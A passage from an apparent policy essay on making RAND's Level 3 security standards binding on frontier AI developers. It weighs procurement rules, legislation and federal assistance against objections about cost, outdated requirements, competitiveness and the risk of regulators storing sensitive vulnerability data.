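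Government enforcement can fail too, often for lack of staff. The office that enforces US health privacy rules was once down to 60 investigators for more than a million organizations, or about one for every 17,000. Understaffing would be much less of a problem for frontier AI, because there are few developers. A team of 60 could assign six people to each of ten companies. The harder problem would be hiring people who understand both AI development and security, since the companies they would inspect can pay them far more.

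Of the four approaches, buying rules are probably the fastest way to make Level 3 binding on leading US developers, because many of them already want government business. A law would take longer but would also cover developers that don't need federal contracts. The government could test the controls on its suppliers before Congress applied them to everyone.

The fourth approach could make RAND's list easier to meet without making it binding. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the National Security Agency and other agencies test developers' defenses, help vet their employees and share intelligence about attackers. They also recommend a single federal contact for developers, because companies complained that the number of agencies was confusing. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further and argue that the federal government must treat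 the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

Their argument is most persuasive above Level 3. A developer can hire testers to imitate a crime syndicate, but it has no good way to learn what a foreign intelligence service is planning. At Level 3, most companies need a reason to spend money on security more than they need secret information.

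### Objections to a mandate

One objection to a mandate is that small developers could not afford it. If each of the 262 controls cost $20,000 a year to run and document, the total would be about $5.2 million. That is roughly 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but more than the revenue of many start-ups. Large developers might welcome a rule that kept small competitors out.

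The usual reply is to apply the strictest rules only to the largest developers, as Illinois does. But in the illustrative law that Mitch and colleagues describe, even developers in the lowest tier have to meet the baseline controls, and a footnote suggests that these could match Level 3. The middle tier starts at 10²³ training operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, took about 7 × 10²³, so it would fall in that tier even though anyone can download its weights. A sensible mandate would exempt such models, as the EU code does by excusing a developer from its security commitment for any model less capable than one already available for download.

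A mandate could also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than a decade. The legal authority for that program then expired in 2023. An old list of requirements could be worse than none if it made AI developers spend money defending against outdated attacks.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by putting the goal in the law, such as stopping organized criminals and insiders, and leaving the list of controls to a body that can revise it quickly. Nevada's payment card law does something similar by requiring the current version of the standard. Federal regulations usually adopt one fixed edition of an outside document, so RAND's later changes would not bind anyone until the agency amended its rule. But automatic updates let a private organization change companies'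 legal duties without a vote, and they can give companies too little time to prepare. When NIST revised SP 800-171 in May 2024, the Defense Department told contractors to keep following the previous version.

Some critics worry that the United States could lose its lead if security rules slow down American companies but not Chinese ones. But the theft of a model could erase that lead much faster. The objection is stronger against requiring Level 4 or 5, which slow research more than Level 3 does.

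A published list of controls also helps attackers, who can skip the attacks that every developer has to block and look for ones the list leaves out. Most of this harm has already happened, though, because RAND's framework is public and NIST's catalogue has been for years. Well-designed controls should work even against someone who has read them. For example, knowing that a company caps its outgoing data doesn't help a thief send more, and the company can keep the exact cap and the location of its decoys secret.

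The greater danger is that a regulator would collect detailed accounts of each company's weaknesses in one place. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online system for the US government's chemical security program that held facilities' security plans and vulnerability assessments, although investigators found no evidence that the hackers had taken any. Illinois lets AI developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site and leave without copies. A federal regulator could inspect developers in the same way, and would then hold less sensitive material that hackers could steal.
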